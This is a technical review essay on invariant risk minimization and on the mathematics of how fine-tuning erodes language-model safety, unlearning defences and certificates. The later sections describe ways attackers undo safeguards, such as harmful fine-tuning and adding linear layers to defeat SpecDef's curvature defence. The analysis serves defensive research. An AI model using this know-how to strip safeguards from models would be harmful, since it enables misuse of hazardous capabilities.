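Kamath and colleagues found that invariant risk minimization can fail even with few dimensions and an ordinary representation. They reduced the coloured-digit problem to two bits. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ represents the digit's shape and equals Y, but with its sign flipped with probability α. X₂ represents the colour and also equals Y, but with its sign flipped with probability β. Only β differs between environments, so the invariant rule uses X₁ alone. The loss is half the squared error.

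"Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?" compares full IRM with a scalar version, in which the classifier can only rescale the output. IRMv1 approaches the scalar version as its penalty weight grows. In the original coloured-digit experiment, the digit's shape disagreed with the label 25% of the time (α = 0.25), and its colour disagreed 10% of the time in one training environment and 20% in the other (β = 0.1 and 0.2). The scalar version finds the right rule there. When β rises to 0.9, so that colour usually indicates the wrong label, that rule's loss is 0.375, compared with 0.985 for ERM.

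With α = 0.1 and training environments at β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, the result is different:

| Method | Rule | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.25 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 X₁ + 0.246 X₂ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.8 X₁ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar version | 0.625 X₁ + 0.331 X₂ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The 0.28 is the paper's figure. The rule in the same row gives 0.30, but the order stays the same. In the flipped environment, the practical version of IRM does worse than ordinary training because it relies more on colour. This harms only its confidence, because all three rules have the same sign as X₁ and so give the same yes-or-no answers.

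The algebra shows where the bad rule comes from. Write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. Rescaling the rule w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ brings no improvement when

w₁² + w₂² + 2ab·w₁w₂ = a·w₁ + b·w₂.

This has to hold for both training values of b. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves 2a·w₁w₂ = w₂. Either w₂ is zero, which gives the invariant rule or the rule that always predicts zero, or w₁ = 1/(2a). In the latter case

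w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)),

which is a real number other than zero only if a² is greater than 1/2. For a shape that is usually right, this means that α must be below about 0.146. The original experiment used 0.25, so its success depended partly on how noisy its labels were. (Léon Bottou, one of the inventors of IRM, supplied this derivation after seeing the first version of the paper.)

Adding environments does not remove the extra solutions, because the equation is linear in b and a rule that satisfies it for two values of b satisfies it for all of them. Additional environments only change which solution has the lowest average loss, and the scalar version selects the invariant rule only if β averages between about 0.29 and 0.71. Increasing the penalty doesn't help either. As the penalty coefficient goes from zero to infinity, IRMv1's solution moves smoothly from the ERM rule to the scalar version's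 rule, and the weight on colour rises from 0.246 to 0.331.

The bad rule has zero penalty because two errors cancel. When shape is 1 and colour is −1, the best prediction is 0.38 in one training environment and 0.50 in the other, but the rule predicts 0.29 in both. When both are 1, it predicts 0.96, slightly more than the best values of 0.95 and 0.93. Multiplying every prediction by the same number can't correct an underestimate and an overestimate at once. A classifier that adjusts each case separately would correct both, but its corrections would differ between environments, so the rule does not satisfy full IRM.

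With neural networks and real images of digits, the effect was milder than the algebra predicts. IRMv1 clearly beat ERM on the original problem, but the two did about equally well at α = 0.1. IRMv1's disadvantage was clearer when Kamath and colleagues used a network that processed shape and colour separately.

Full IRM can also fail. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two inputs each have a stable relationship with the label, but no invariant rule can use both. A rule using the first input has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. A rule using the second has a slightly lower loss in every training environment, but its loss elsewhere can reach 0.5, which is no better than always predicting zero. IRM picks the invariant rule with the lowest training loss, so it picks the second. Requiring the joint distribution of label and features to be the same in every environment would prevent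 this, but Kamath and colleagues consider that too strict, because it is impossible whenever the proportions of labels differ between environments.

They also ask when an invariance found in training extends to new environments. Suppose the environment depends on the setting of a dial. If the dependence is analytic, meaning that its behaviour on any small stretch determines it everywhere, almost any two training environments are enough for the invariance to extend under full IRM when the data take finitely many values. For the scalar version, their proof needs a continuous range of training environments. Continuous dependence alone is not enough, because the first quarter-turn might change only β and the rest only α, and then a rule that is invariant over the first quarter fails later.

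### Exact invariance and finite data

All the results for the two-bit problem so far assume that the learner knows the exact distributions. Kamath and colleagues show that the exact constraint is fragile when the learner has only finite samples. If three environments all have α = 0.25, the best weight on X₁ is 0.5 in each, and IRM finds it. In finite samples, the observed values of α might be 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. The best weights on X₁ would then be 0.51, 0.49 and 0.498, so no single weight would be optimal in all three. In a test with values like these and similarly small errors in β, the scalar version of IRM always predicted zero.

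IRMv1 avoids this at moderate penalty weights because it tolerates small violations. But as the weight increased in the same test, the solution stayed close to the one for exact data and then abruptly dropped to zero. The weight should therefore grow with the amount of data, at a suitable rate. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose it. The obvious method, keeping whichever setting does best on data from the training environments, favours the unstable feature.

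### The comparison with ordinary training

The difficulty of choosing settings also affects comparisons between methods, because tuning only one of them on the test data favours that method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) aims to compare methods under equal conditions. The conference version (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021) covers 14 algorithms and seven image datasets. Each dataset consists of several "domains", such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain at a time, trained on the others and measured accuracy on the hidden one. They tried 20 random settings of each algorithm for each hidden domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

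They chose among the 20 settings in three ways. The table gives the average accuracy over all seven datasets for ERM, for IRM and for CORAL, a method that makes the mean and covariance of the features match across domains:

| Data used to choose the settings | ERM | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out examples from the training domains | 66.6% | 65.4% | 67.5% |
| Each training domain in turn, left out of training | 63.2% | 62.0% | 65.0% |
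| Examples from the hidden domain itself | 68.7% | 66.9% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found no statistically significant improvement over ERM from any algorithm. They also conclude that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point, which is slightly too strong, since CORAL leads by 1.8 points in the middle row. Replacing the network with a larger one of the same type raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points, a larger gain than any of the special algorithms gave. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) improved the baseline further in *ERM++* by adding several refinements to ordinary training, each of which raised accuracy, in some cases by more than 2%.

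IRM's deficit in the top row comes almost entirely from one dataset, DomainNet, where IRM scored 33.9% and ERM scored 40.9%. On the other six datasets, the gap averages a quarter of a percentage point, so IRM mostly neither helped nor hurt.

The coloured digits are the one dataset built to show IRM's advantage. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the hidden domain, IRM scored 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. When they used held-out examples from the training domains instead, the scores were 52.0% and 51.5%. IRM can therefore find a better rule on this problem, but someone without data from the hidden domain would not know which settings produce it. For this reason, they regard an algorithm as incomplete if it has no method for choosing its settings. They also say that their negative result applies only to their experimental setting.

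### Where IRM still has an advantage

Most of these datasets may not contain the problem that IRM is meant to solve. According to the 2020 version, in all of them except the coloured digits, moving to a new domain changes what the images look like but probably not how an image relates to its label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves that under such a "covariate shift" IRM and ERM approach the same rule as the data grow, and need similar amounts of data to get there, so their results should be nearly equal on such datasets.

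IRM provably outperforms ERM when the label influences some of the inputs, or when a hidden common cause links them. In the models that Ahuja and colleagues study, ERM remains biased even with infinite data. IRM, with a small slack ε in its constraint, comes within order √ε of the ideal rule using on the order of 1/ε² samples. The slack allows for sampling error, which partly addresses the worry about finite data. Experiments on four versions of the coloured digits agreed with the theory. IRM did much better than ERM on the three with hidden causes or inputs influenced by the label, and neither method clearly won under covariate shift.

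The proof covers linear and polynomial models and requires on the order of nᵖ environments, where n is the number of inputs and p is the degree of the polynomial. For 100 inputs and degree 2, that is on the order of 10,000 environments. The proof doesn't conflict with Theorem 6.1, which allows any mixing function that preserves the information, but it gives little assurance for a complex model with only a handful of environments.

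Another defence is that researchers have trained and tested IRM badly. In *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that nearly all earlier work on the coloured digits had computed each training step from all 50,000 images at once, which makes it easier for training to get stuck in a poor solution. Using small batches raised the average accuracy of seven IRM variants from 67.02% to 68.44% and narrowed the gap between the best and worst variants from 2.5 points to 1.1. Some of the apparent progress from one variant to the next may therefore have been due to batch size.

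This is an improvement, but it doesn't fix the failure in the two-bit example. The scalar version's exact optimum there is the wrong rule, so a better optimiser would only get closer to it. Rosenfeld and colleagues also extend their proofs to several newer variants that penalise something else, such as differences in the loss between environments.

Zhang and colleagues also criticise testing in a single new environment, even one very different from those in training, because it can give a false impression of invariance. They therefore measure accuracy across a range of test environments. In the two-bit problem, for example, the extra solution with a negative weight on colour, 0.625 X₁ − 0.331 X₂, has a loss of only 0.12 in the flipped environment, compared with 0.18 for the truly invariant rule. It would rank first in a test in that environment alone, though its loss at β = 0.2 is 0.35.

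## The mathematics of how fine-tuning changes safety behaviour

In invariance theory, a prediction rule stays fixed while the data change. Fine-tuning nearly reverses this, since the model's weights change while the harmful requests stay the same. Any guarantee therefore depends on how training changes the weights and on how sensitive the safety behaviour is to those changes.

### One step of training

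Let T be the loss on the new task and S a safety loss, which is low when the model behaves safely. S could be, for example, the average negative log-probability of the refusals that the developer wants. Fine-tuning moves the weights a small step of size η against the gradient of T. The safety loss then changes by about

−η ∇S·∇T + (η²/2) ∇Tᵀ H ∇T,

where H is the Hessian of S, the matrix of its second derivatives. The first term depends on the overlap between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, training on the task also makes the model safer, and if they point in opposite directions, it makes the model less safe. The second term depends on curvature, meaning how sharply S bends upwards in the direction of the step.

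Some defences remove the part of each update that lies along directions estimated to be important for safety. But a lack of overlap between the gradients is only limited evidence that fine-tuning will preserve safety, because thorough safety training leaves the weights near a minimum of S, where ∇S is close to zero. The first-order term is then close to zero for every dataset, including a harmful one, and the curvature term determines the damage.

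The curvature term is also small if the step avoids the directions in which S bends sharply. In a model with billions of weights, a random step nearly always avoids them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* proves that if d of n directions matter for safety, they typically account for about d/n of a random step's squared length. For 100 directions out of eight billion, that is one part in 80 million. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this on real models by adding random noise to the weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per weight.

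Fine-tuning steps are not random, however. And even if the first step is harmless, it changes the gradient that determines the next one.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, which both start at zero, with

T = −x − cxy
S = (k/2)y².

Safety depends only on y, and S starts at its minimum. The gradient of T at the start is (−1, 0), so the first step changes x but not y, and both terms of the expansion are zero. But the gradient of T with respect to y is −cx, which becomes nonzero once x changes. With c = 1 and steps of size 0.1, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0), then (0.2, 0.01), then (0.301, 0.03).

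For very small steps, let t be the number of steps times their size. Then x grows like t and y like ct²/2, so to leading order

S ≈ kc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the amount of early training multiplies the damage by about 16. Someone who checked the gradients before training, or the model after one step, would find nothing wrong.

In this example it is easy to prevent the damage by cancelling the update to y at every step, though a single check at the start is not enough. This is harder in a real model because the directions that matter for safety may shift as the weights change.

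### The fourth-power law

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (February 2026) states this mechanism as a general theorem. It assumes that the released model already behaves exactly as the developer wants on the safety data (an appendix weakens this assumption). S is then at its minimum at the starting weights, and a small change Δ in the weights raises it by about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher information matrix. F measures how much the model's output probabilities shift when the weights move in a given direction.

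The theorem applies when three conditions hold, which the paper calls the Alignment Instability Condition:

- F has d large eigenvalues, each at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε. Safety is therefore sensitive to only d directions.
- The task gradient g has almost no component in those directions: its length there is at most ε.
- The curvature of the task loss bends training towards them: ‖F^½ P ∇g g‖ ≥ γ, where P projects onto the d directions and ∇g is the Hessian of the task loss.

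In the two-weight model, the only sensitive direction is y, ε is zero and γ is c√k. In general, the theorem shows that the drift into the sensitive directions, weighted by F, is at least γt²/2 minus a term proportional to εt and another of order t³. Squaring the drift gives the paper's main result, that the safety loss grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴ for a short initial period. (The formal statement has an extra factor λ, which the proof does not produce.) Growth of order t⁴ would explain why refusals can seem stable for a while and then collapse.

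However, the proof has a gap. The formula ½ΔᵀFΔ has an error of up to the order of the cube of the distance moved, and that distance grows like t. The argument therefore gives a lower bound on the damage of a multiple of γ²t⁴ minus a term of order t³. When t is small, t³ is much larger than t⁴, so the bound may be negative, in which case it doesn't rule out zero damage.

The two-weight model avoids the problem only because its S is exactly quadratic. Replace it with

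S = (k/2)(y − cx²/2)².

The curvature at the start is the same as before, and all three conditions still hold. But training now runs almost exactly along the floor of a curved valley, and to leading order S grows only as kc⁶t⁸/128. The paper's appendix on rotating sensitive directions adds a condition that excludes this example, but its proof subtracts the same t³ term. So the fourth-power law applies when the safety loss is close to quadratic and the sensitive directions stay roughly fixed. It does not establish the paper's claim that the damage is "structurally inevitable".

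The paper's experiments support parts of the theory. In two small models, a few large eigenvalues dominated F, as the first condition requires. The paper also computed an "overlap score", ΔᵀFΔ, from the weight changes that fine-tuning produced. When fine-tuning could change all the weights, the score was higher for most of the datasets that damaged safety than for ordinary ones. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to safety damage.

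The score needs the weight changes as input, so one can compute it only after fine-tuning the model. It also cannot distinguish damage that began with the first step from damage due to later drift. The paper did not measure γ, because calculating the curvature of the task loss required too much compute, and it did not test whether the damage grows with the fourth power of training time.

The same data can also have very different effects on different models. After full fine-tuning on 100 school mathematics problems, the average harmfulness of Qwen3-1.7B's answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.24 to 3.42. For LLaMA-3.2-3B it rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. A difference in γ could explain this, but so could many other things.

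### Sharpness that appears during training

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the role of gradient overlap more directly in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 examples from the harmless Alpaca dataset whose gradients were least similar to the gradient on harmful data. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from 6% to 53%. It rose to 76% with 100 random examples, and to 67% with examples selected in a different way. Low overlap therefore reduced the damage, but most of it remained, although even the least similar examples in Alpaca may have had some overlap.

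With five passes over the data in batches of 20, this took only 25 training steps. But the recipe was harsh enough that fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, 100 examples did not harm refusals, but after 5,000 examples the unsafe share was 45%.

Guo and colleagues agree with *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that safety depends on a small number of directions. The largest eigenvalue accounted for 49% of the curvature they measured for refusals, and 27% for science questions. The two accounts differ on when the curvature appears. In the fourth-power theorem, the sensitive directions are sharp from the start and the training path bends into them. Guo and colleagues find that safety training had made the model about a hundred times flatter in most layers, and that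 fine-tuning on harmless data then made the last layers sharp again. In one part of the final layer, sharpness rose by a factor of 11.2 for refusals and 1.2 for science questions. If Guo and colleagues are right, a matrix F computed from the released model is a poor guide to what happens during later fine-tuning.

The rise in sharpness may be a result of the lost refusals rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues estimate sharpness from the squared gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. Those gradients are tiny when the model is almost certain to refuse, and they grow when refusal becomes unlikely.

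Their main causal experiment has a similar weakness. They copied the internal state after the final layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. But the model computes its next word directly from that state, so copying it would reverse almost any change in behaviour.

There is better evidence that the damage is shallow. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the share of unsafe answers back to zero. For one version of the model with extra safety training, starting each answer with a phrase like "I'm sorry" cut the share from 60% to 2%. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' finding that weakened models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. It also means that a developer who controls the fine-tuning can easily repair the damage, but this doesn't help if an attacker controls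 the fine-tuning.

### Using curvature as protection

Curvature also limits how fast a model can learn, and a developer can try to exploit this. For the loss (L/2)z², where L is the curvature, a gradient step of size η turns z into (1 − ηL)z. If η is larger than 2/L, each step overshoots by more than the last and training diverges. In a model with many weights, the direction with the highest curvature therefore limits the step size for all the others.

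Rescaling a model's weights can make it sharper without changing its outputs. Suppose a model multiplies its input by ab, where a and b are weights, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². With a = b = 1, the largest curvature is 2, so step sizes just under 1 are stable. With a = 1,000 and b = 0.001, the outputs are the same, but the largest curvature is about a million and stable step sizes must be below about 0.000002.

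SpecDef, the method Rosati and colleagues propose in their work on convergence rates, does something similar in a full network. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches its inputs in different directions. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a number α and compensates for the change elsewhere in the network. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the largest curvature of the loss that rises in proportion to the largest singular value of a suitable weight matrix. The bound also contains factors that measure how well neighbouring parts of the network line up, and it is useless if any of these is zero.

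Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef on a version of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, an attacker could raise accuracy on the WMDP biology questions above 60% in an average of 26 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With α = 10,000, every run at all five learning rates diverged, most within about ten steps, and accuracy stayed near 20%. They count a run as divergent if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, doubles. In the same tests, ordinary fine-tuning defeated all the earlier defences they tried. SpecDef changed scores on general benchmarks by at most about a point.

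Protecting refusals took a much larger α. At α = 10,000 and the lowest learning rate, fine-tuning on harmful answers still produced an average harmfulness score of 0.62, and every run diverged only at α = 1,000,000. A moderate α seemed to help the attacker. At the lowest learning rate, runs took 293 steps to pass the harmfulness threshold without SpecDef, but at α = 1,000 they ended after 33 steps on average, with a score of 0.67. Rosati and colleagues expected this, because higher curvature can also mean larger gradients, which speed up learning as long as training stays stable.

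These results also show that the theory doesn't quite establish a minimum number of steps for an attack. The classical theorems the paper relies on concern the worst case over a whole class of loss functions. Higher curvature raises the number of steps that those theorems guarantee to be enough, but it does not prove that a particular attack needs more steps.

A more basic limitation is that SpecDef blocks all training, including a customer's harmless fine-tuning. The model keeps its safety behaviour only because nobody can usefully fine-tune it, so it fails the trainability condition. Rosati and colleagues suggest that future versions might block training only on particular kinds of data.

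### The price of undoing it

The same paper proves that this kind of protection cannot be strong against someone who understands it. Let M be the largest singular value of any weight matrix in a network with n layers. For any whole number k, an attacker can reduce this value to the k-th root of M by adding at most (k − 1)n linear layers. Reducing it to 10 takes k = 6 if M is a million, and k = 9 if the developer raises M to a billion. The number of layers the attacker has to add therefore grows only with the logarithm of the developer's multiplier.

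Rosati and colleagues measured the resources needed to restore fast training in SmolLM2-360M, a small chat model whose refusals normally disappear within ten steps of fine-tuning. With SpecDef on every layer, the model had to grow to about four times its original size at α = 100,000 and about ten times at α = 10 million. At the higher setting, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. These increases might deter a casual user but would hardly matter to a state or a well-funded group.

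A companion result extends the theorem beyond SpecDef to every method that raises curvature without limit while leaving the outputs nearly unchanged. It assumes bounded inputs and network components that do not amplify signals too much, which is roughly true of standard architectures. Under these assumptions, any such method must act through the weight matrices, so the attack applies to it.

The paper goes further and concludes that the attack defeats any defence that works by slowing harmful training. This conclusion rests partly on arguments against two other ways to slow training: placing the model in a bad local minimum, or moving it far from the weights the attacker wants. Rosati and colleagues reject the first because such minima are rare, hard to find and easy to escape. They reject the second because a pretrained model is already close to good solutions for most tasks, and because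 earlier attempts failed. These are good reasons to doubt both methods, but they aren't proofs. The theorem also doesn't apply to protection that doesn't depend on the speed of training, such as keeping harmful knowledge out of the model in the first place, or using hardware and encryption to control who can run or change the model.

### What a certificate could say

A different kind of guarantee would concern where training ends and ignore how fast it gets there. A certificate in weight space would state a radius r and prove that

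S(θ + Δ) ≤ τ for every change Δ of length at most r,

where τ is the highest safety loss the developer accepts. The adaptation class then contains every recipe that ends within the radius, whatever its data or optimiser. Someone has to keep the weights inside it, for example by moving them back to the edge whenever a step takes them out. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service can do this, but nobody can impose it on people who have downloaded the weights.

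The guarantee would also cover only what S measures. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Position* about the better-known certificates for changes to a model's input. Those certificates prove that a prediction stays the same when the input changes by up to some distance, but not that the prediction was right. A classifier that always gives the same answer gets a perfect certificate. Likewise, a certificate for refusals on 500 test requests would not cover requests or jailbreaks outside the test.

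The simplest way to estimate a radius uses curvature. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) derives

r = √(2(τ − S(θ)) / λmax),

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of S. This is an approximation and not a certificate, because it uses the curvature at a single point, and the curvature may be higher elsewhere within the radius.

The formula is exact in the original two-weight model, and it shows why a radius can be much too cautious. With k = 100, c = 1 and τ = 0.005, the radius is 0.01, and training moves the weights outside it at about t = 0.01. But almost all of that movement is in x, which has no effect on safety. S reaches its limit only at about t = 0.14, after fourteen times as much training.

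### A radius from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a proof, but for the average behaviour of many copies of a model with random Gaussian noise added to their weights, rather than for the model itself. Chen and colleagues use this idea to bound the damage from any fine-tuning in terms of how much random noise a model tolerates. Cullen and colleagues give the standard formula for changes to the input. Applied to weights, with two possible outcomes, it becomes r = σΦ⁻¹(p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that behave safely and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance less than r, most of the noisy copies remain safe.

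For Qwen2.5-7B, at least 90% of random directions were harmless at σ = 0.01, which gives a certified radius of 0.01 × 1.28, or about 0.013. The model has about 7.6 billion weights, so the noise has a typical length of 0.01 × √7,600,000,000, or about 870. The certified radius is therefore nearly 70,000 times shorter than random changes that are mostly harmless.

Ordinary fine-tuning exceeds this radius at once. AdamW, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by about the learning rate in its first step, unless the rate starts lower and builds up. At a learning rate of one millionth, the lowest in the SpecDef tests, the first step over all the weights has a length of about 0.09, seven times the radius. The gap widens as models get larger, because the step's length grows with the square root of the number of weights and the radius given by the formula does not.

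For present models, even a better proof may not give a much larger radius. Chen and colleagues also searched for the most damaging direction. In each of the three models they show, even the smallest distance they tried in that direction destroyed all the abilities they measured. A radius that is valid for all directions cannot be larger than that distance.

Real fine-tuning lies between the random and the worst case. Changes in the direction of the official long-context version of Qwen2.5-7B were about as harmless as random ones. Changes in the direction produced by training on Alpaca damaged safety sooner, and in the direction produced by ten steps on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly while other abilities survived. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a similar contrast for Llama-2-7B in *AsFT*. The model stayed safe over a wide range along the line between its weights before and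 after safety training, but only over a narrow range in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. A single radius for all directions has to be small enough for the worst one, so it rules out much harmless training.

### Different limits for different weights

A certificate can allow for this by giving each weight its own range. Together, these ranges form a box, and in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the largest box in which a model provably keeps its performance on an old task. For every test input, they compute the lowest and highest value each neuron can take when the weights vary within the box, working layer by layer to get limits on the output. They then enlarge the box as far as those limits allow. During later training, they move any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest permitted value.

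A finite test set adds some uncertainty. With 1,000 test examples, the accuracy one can guarantee at 99% confidence is about five percentage points lower than the accuracy measured on the test set.

The method works less well on deep networks because it treats the ranges of different neurons as independent even when their values are linked. If a network computes a number between 1.8 and 2.2 and then subtracts that number from itself, the answer is always zero, but the method only bounds it between −0.4 and 0.4. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues expect them to leave the early layers of deep networks with almost no freedom to change. *SafeAdapt* (2026), which applies the same method to agents trained by reinforcement learning, reports the same limitation.

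No certificate of this kind seems to exist yet for refusal or unlearning in a complete language model. The closest examples are two tests by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, on detecting hate speech and on judging sentiment in several languages. In both, a language model with fixed weights turned each text into a list of numbers, and the certificate covered only the single linear layer that classified those numbers. The certificate guaranteed a useful minimum accuracy on the original task, but errors cannot accumulate across layers when there is only one, and the classifier does not generate text.

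The guarantee on the old task holds whatever the next task is, but in their experiments, how much the model could still learn depended heavily on knowing that task in advance. A small network learned to recognise some handwritten digits and then had to learn others while its weights stayed inside the box. Accuracy on the new digits averaged 20% with an ordinary box, but reached 73% when the researchers used a few examples of the new digits to decide which weights should have more room to change. The best result without such examples was 39%.

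## Treating fine-tuning tasks as environments

A developer who releases a model rarely knows which task it will be fine-tuned on next, but does have other tasks to practise on. Invariant LLM unlearning (ILU), a method by Wang and colleagues, treats each available fine-tuning dataset as an environment in the sense of invariant risk minimization, and adds the IRMv1 penalty on that dataset to the unlearning loss. Wang and colleagues want to avoid meta-learning, which simulates a customer's fine-tuning during unlearning and computes gradients through the simulated steps. The penalty needs no simulation, so it takes much less compute.

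### The ILU objective

ILU looks for the weights θ that minimise

ℓᵤ(θ) + λ Σᵢ ‖∇_w ℓᵢ(w∘θ; Dᵢ)‖², with the gradient taken at w = 1.

ℓᵤ is the unlearning loss of RMU or NPO, which is the forget loss plus γ times the retain loss. To unlearn hazardous biology, the forget loss uses a collection of biology articles and the retain loss uses text from Wikipedia. Dᵢ is the i-th fine-tuning dataset, for example school mathematics problems with their solutions, and ℓᵢ is the loss that a customer would minimise on it. The gradient and the dummy number w, which rescales the model's output, are those of IRMv1. λ weights the penalty. Wang and colleagues give a search range of 0.1 to 2 for λ, but in their sensitivity test, values above 0.1 could harm forgetting and 0.05 gave little protection.

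The formula is IRMv1 with ℓᵤ in place of the summed losses on the environments. The penalty is therefore computed only on mathematics and the rest of the objective only on biology and Wikipedia, so no term rewards the model for doing well at mathematics. This matters because IRM relies on its accuracy term to exclude trivial predictors that incur no penalty. Under ILU, a model that assigned equal probability to every possible next word whenever it was given a mathematics problem would also incur no penalty. Only the retain loss discourages this, and it does so indirectly.

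### Do fine-tuning tasks behave like environments?

Arjovsky and colleagues assume that all environments share one variable Y, which depends on its direct causes in the same way on average. Photographs of cows from two countries fit this assumption, but school mathematics and sorting news stories do not, because their inputs and answers differ and they share no Y whose causes the penalty could isolate.

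Every fine-tuning task for a language model can be described as predicting the next word from the preceding text, but the environments then hardly overlap, since no mathematics problem is also a news story. IRM's condition compares environments only where the same features occur in both, so a model whose features distinguish the two kinds of text can satisfy it without having learned anything stable. Kamath and colleagues cite an argument by Ahuja and colleagues that IRM can beat ordinary training only when the environments overlap substantially.

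The behaviour that the developer wants to protect is also missing from the environments. Wang and colleagues choose datasets unrelated to the forgotten material, meaning that training on one moves the weights in a direction nearly perpendicular to training on the other. When they used the forgotten biology text itself as the dataset, the protection was weaker. They attribute this to a conflict between the unlearning loss, which lowers accuracy on that text, and the penalty, which may raise it. That seems plausible, but choosing unrelated datasets is the reverse of the causal theory, in which environments are informative because they show the mechanism of interest under varied conditions.

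Even a perfect invariance theorem would not show that a safety property survives fine-tuning, because it would cover how the released model performs on new data, and fine-tuning changes the model itself. A model could generalise flawlessly from mathematics to film reviews and still regain biology knowledge that had been removed when someone trains it on film reviews.

Being optimal would be enough in one case. If the gradient of the customer's loss were zero with respect to every weight, gradient descent on that loss would not change the model, so its safety behaviour would stay the same. This is probably the best reading of Wang and colleagues' aim of keeping the model stationary under fine-tuning. But customers fine-tune a model because it is not yet optimal for their task, and Wang and colleagues count it as a success that ILU models learn new tasks about as well as others do. *Not All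 Change Is Damage* (2026), a later paper on unlearning, also requires both lasting forgetting and the capacity to learn new tasks. The weights therefore have to change. Safety requires the safety loss to stay low while the customer's loss falls, and a condition on the customer's loss alone can't ensure that.

### A single environment

By default, ILU uses a single dataset, GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems. With only one environment, the best classifier w for that environment automatically meets IRM's constraint, so IRM reduces to ordinary training. The linear theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues doesn't apply either, because it always requires more than one environment.

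Measures of invariance become uninformative in the same way. *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) compares versions of IRM by how much a model's overconfidence varies between environments. A model that is equally overconfident in every environment counts as invariant, so every model passes this test when there is only one environment.

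Wang and colleagues also tried ILU with three datasets (mathematics, news and pronouns) and found no advantage over mathematics alone. They suspect that more datasets make the optimisation harder, since the unlearning direction must then not conflict with any of several fine-tuning directions. They may be right, but if ILU worked by finding an invariant predictor, varied environments should help, because each rules out some false solutions. The result suggests that any protection comes from another effect of the penalty on the model. This could be a smoother loss landscape, which Wang and colleagues mention as a likely reason why ILU models learn new tasks well.

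### What the penalty measures

The expression w∘θ does not specify what w multiplies. When a model has several outputs, Arjovsky and colleagues multiply them all by the same number. A language model's outputs are its logits, the scores for each possible next word that it converts into probabilities, so the natural assumption is that w multiplies the logits. The rest of this analysis depends on that assumption and comes from calculation rather than experiment.

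Take one position in a text, with logits zₖ, probabilities pₖ and correct next word a. The derivative of the loss with respect to w, at w = 1, is

Σₖ pₖzₖ − z_a.

This is the average logit under the model's own probabilities, minus the logit of the correct word. ILU averages it over the dataset and squares the result, so each dataset contributes a single number. That number is zero when making the model slightly more or less confident about everything would not reduce its loss to first order. In effect, the penalty measures whether the model's overall confidence on school mathematics is right.

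The last layer of a language model usually multiplies an internal state by a matrix W to get the logits. The derivative above then equals the inner product of W and the gradient of the loss with respect to W. The penalty is zero when the two are perpendicular, so the gradient can still point in any of the millions of other directions.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and receives two inputs equally often. For both, its logit for "yes" is 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.881. The true rates differ:

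| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability of "yes" | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| True rate of "yes" | 0.981 | 0.781 |
| Derivative of the loss with respect to w | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| Gradient of the loss on the logit | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Best logit | 3.94 | 1.27 |

The derivatives with respect to w cancel, so the penalty is zero, but the weights still move because the gradients on the two logits act separately. Training raises the first logit and lowers the second, and if it can adjust them freely, the average loss falls from 0.365 to 0.310.

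Whether this harms safety depends on what else those weights do. Suppose a single weight u starts at zero, the logits are 2 + u for input A and 2 − u for input B, and the logit for refusing a harmful request is 3 − 5u. Training on the two inputs moves u to about 0.91, which lowers the probability of a refusal from 95% to 18%. If the refusal logit were 3 regardless of u, that probability would stay at 95%. The penalty is zero in both cases because it doesn't depend on how u affects refusals.

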